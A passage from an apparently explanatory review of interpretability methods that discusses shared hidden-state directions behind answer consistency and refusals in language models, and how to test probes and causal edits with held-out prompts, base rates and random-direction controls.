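Lavi and colleagues also added the scores from two directions, which raised the average F1 only from 82.3 to 82.5 percent with refitted cutoffs. They chose the second direction in the same way as the first, so it may have carried much the same information, and the small gain doesn't show that one direction contains everything relevant. For refusals of harmful requests, an early account was based on a single direction, but later work found several.

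Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found strong evidence for a single shared direction behind another behavior, consistency with an earlier answer. Armstrong gave 22 models a conversation in which they had already answered a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a second question about the same thing. Changing the first answer from "No" to "Yes" shifted the log-odds of the second answer. For each question, Armstrong computed a direction from the difference between the hidden states at the two versions of the first answer, then averaged these directions into one shared direction.

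Removing the shared direction across a band of layers left at most 15 percent of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left 75 to 106 percent in the instruction-tuned models. In a separate test, Armstrong split the difference between the two conversations into a shared part and a part specific to the question, then copied the parts from one conversation into the other. The specific part carried at most 16 percent of the effect. Some of this sharing comes from the design, because the two conversations always differ by the same pair of words. The direction also affects more than consistency. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing it changed 40 percent of answers to single questions, even when Armstrong left the first token of the text untouched to limit side effects.

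Even with one shared direction, the same projection would predict opposite answers in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 under two different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). When the prompt asked the model to act as a survey respondent, an earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for only 12 percent of question pairs. When it asked the model to be a helpful assistant, the figure was 81 percent.

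### Using a reading as a forecast

What we can conclude from measuring the hidden state depends on whether we want to predict the next token, predict the whole response, or find the cause of a behavior.

| Question | Evidence needed | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two tokens is more likely to come next? | The last state's projection on the readout direction, with any bias included | A third token wins, or sampling picks the less likely one |
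| What will the whole response do? | A probe that predicts the model's own responses to new prompts | The probe relies on wording or topic, or its cutoff doesn't suit the new prompts |
| Does this direction affect the behavior? | An edit that changes the response more than comparable random edits do | The edit damages other abilities, or works by a route the model doesn't normally use |

A forecast needs to be tested on held-out prompts that differ from the training prompts in more than their details, though it doesn't need causal evidence. Lavi and colleagues' direction would have looked reliable on new questions from SQuAD, and the problem with the cutoff appeared only on a different dataset. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that flexible probes need particular care here.

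Probes need a separate test on new wordings, where Ding and Zhang's were much less accurate. Armstrong's result shows that the system prompt should vary too.

Researchers should score a forecast by how well it matches what the model wrote, and report separately how often the model was right. They should also compare the forecast with ones that need no probe, such as always predicting the most common response or asking the model to answer immediately. Sadeghi and Becker used the entropy of the first answer token as one such baseline.

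AUC alone isn't enough to judge how well a probe predicts a rare behavior. Suppose a model declines 50 of 1,000 prompts, and a probe flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It flags 45 prompts correctly and 95 incorrectly, so only about a third of its flags are right. The AUC would be the same if the model declined half the prompts, because it doesn't depend on how common the behavior is.

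Sampling also limits accuracy. If a model declines a prompt 52 percent of the time, no forecast from the prompt's hidden state can be right about a single sampled response more than 52 percent of the time. For such prompts, forecasting the refusal rate and checking it against many samples makes more sense.

The main control for a causal claim is a set of random directions matched to the tested direction in length or, better, in how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text. One random direction isn't enough, as Steele and colleagues' color experiments showed. When there are only two possible answers, researchers should also report whether the edit can push the model toward either one, because an edit that makes the model answer at random will flip about half of its answers.

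Each of these tests applies to only one version of a model. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 come from the same base model, but Armstrong found that a step along the shared direction toward "Yes" made "Yes" less likely for 14 percent of questions in one and 96 percent in the other. A forecast that worked before an update could therefore be wrong for most questions after it.
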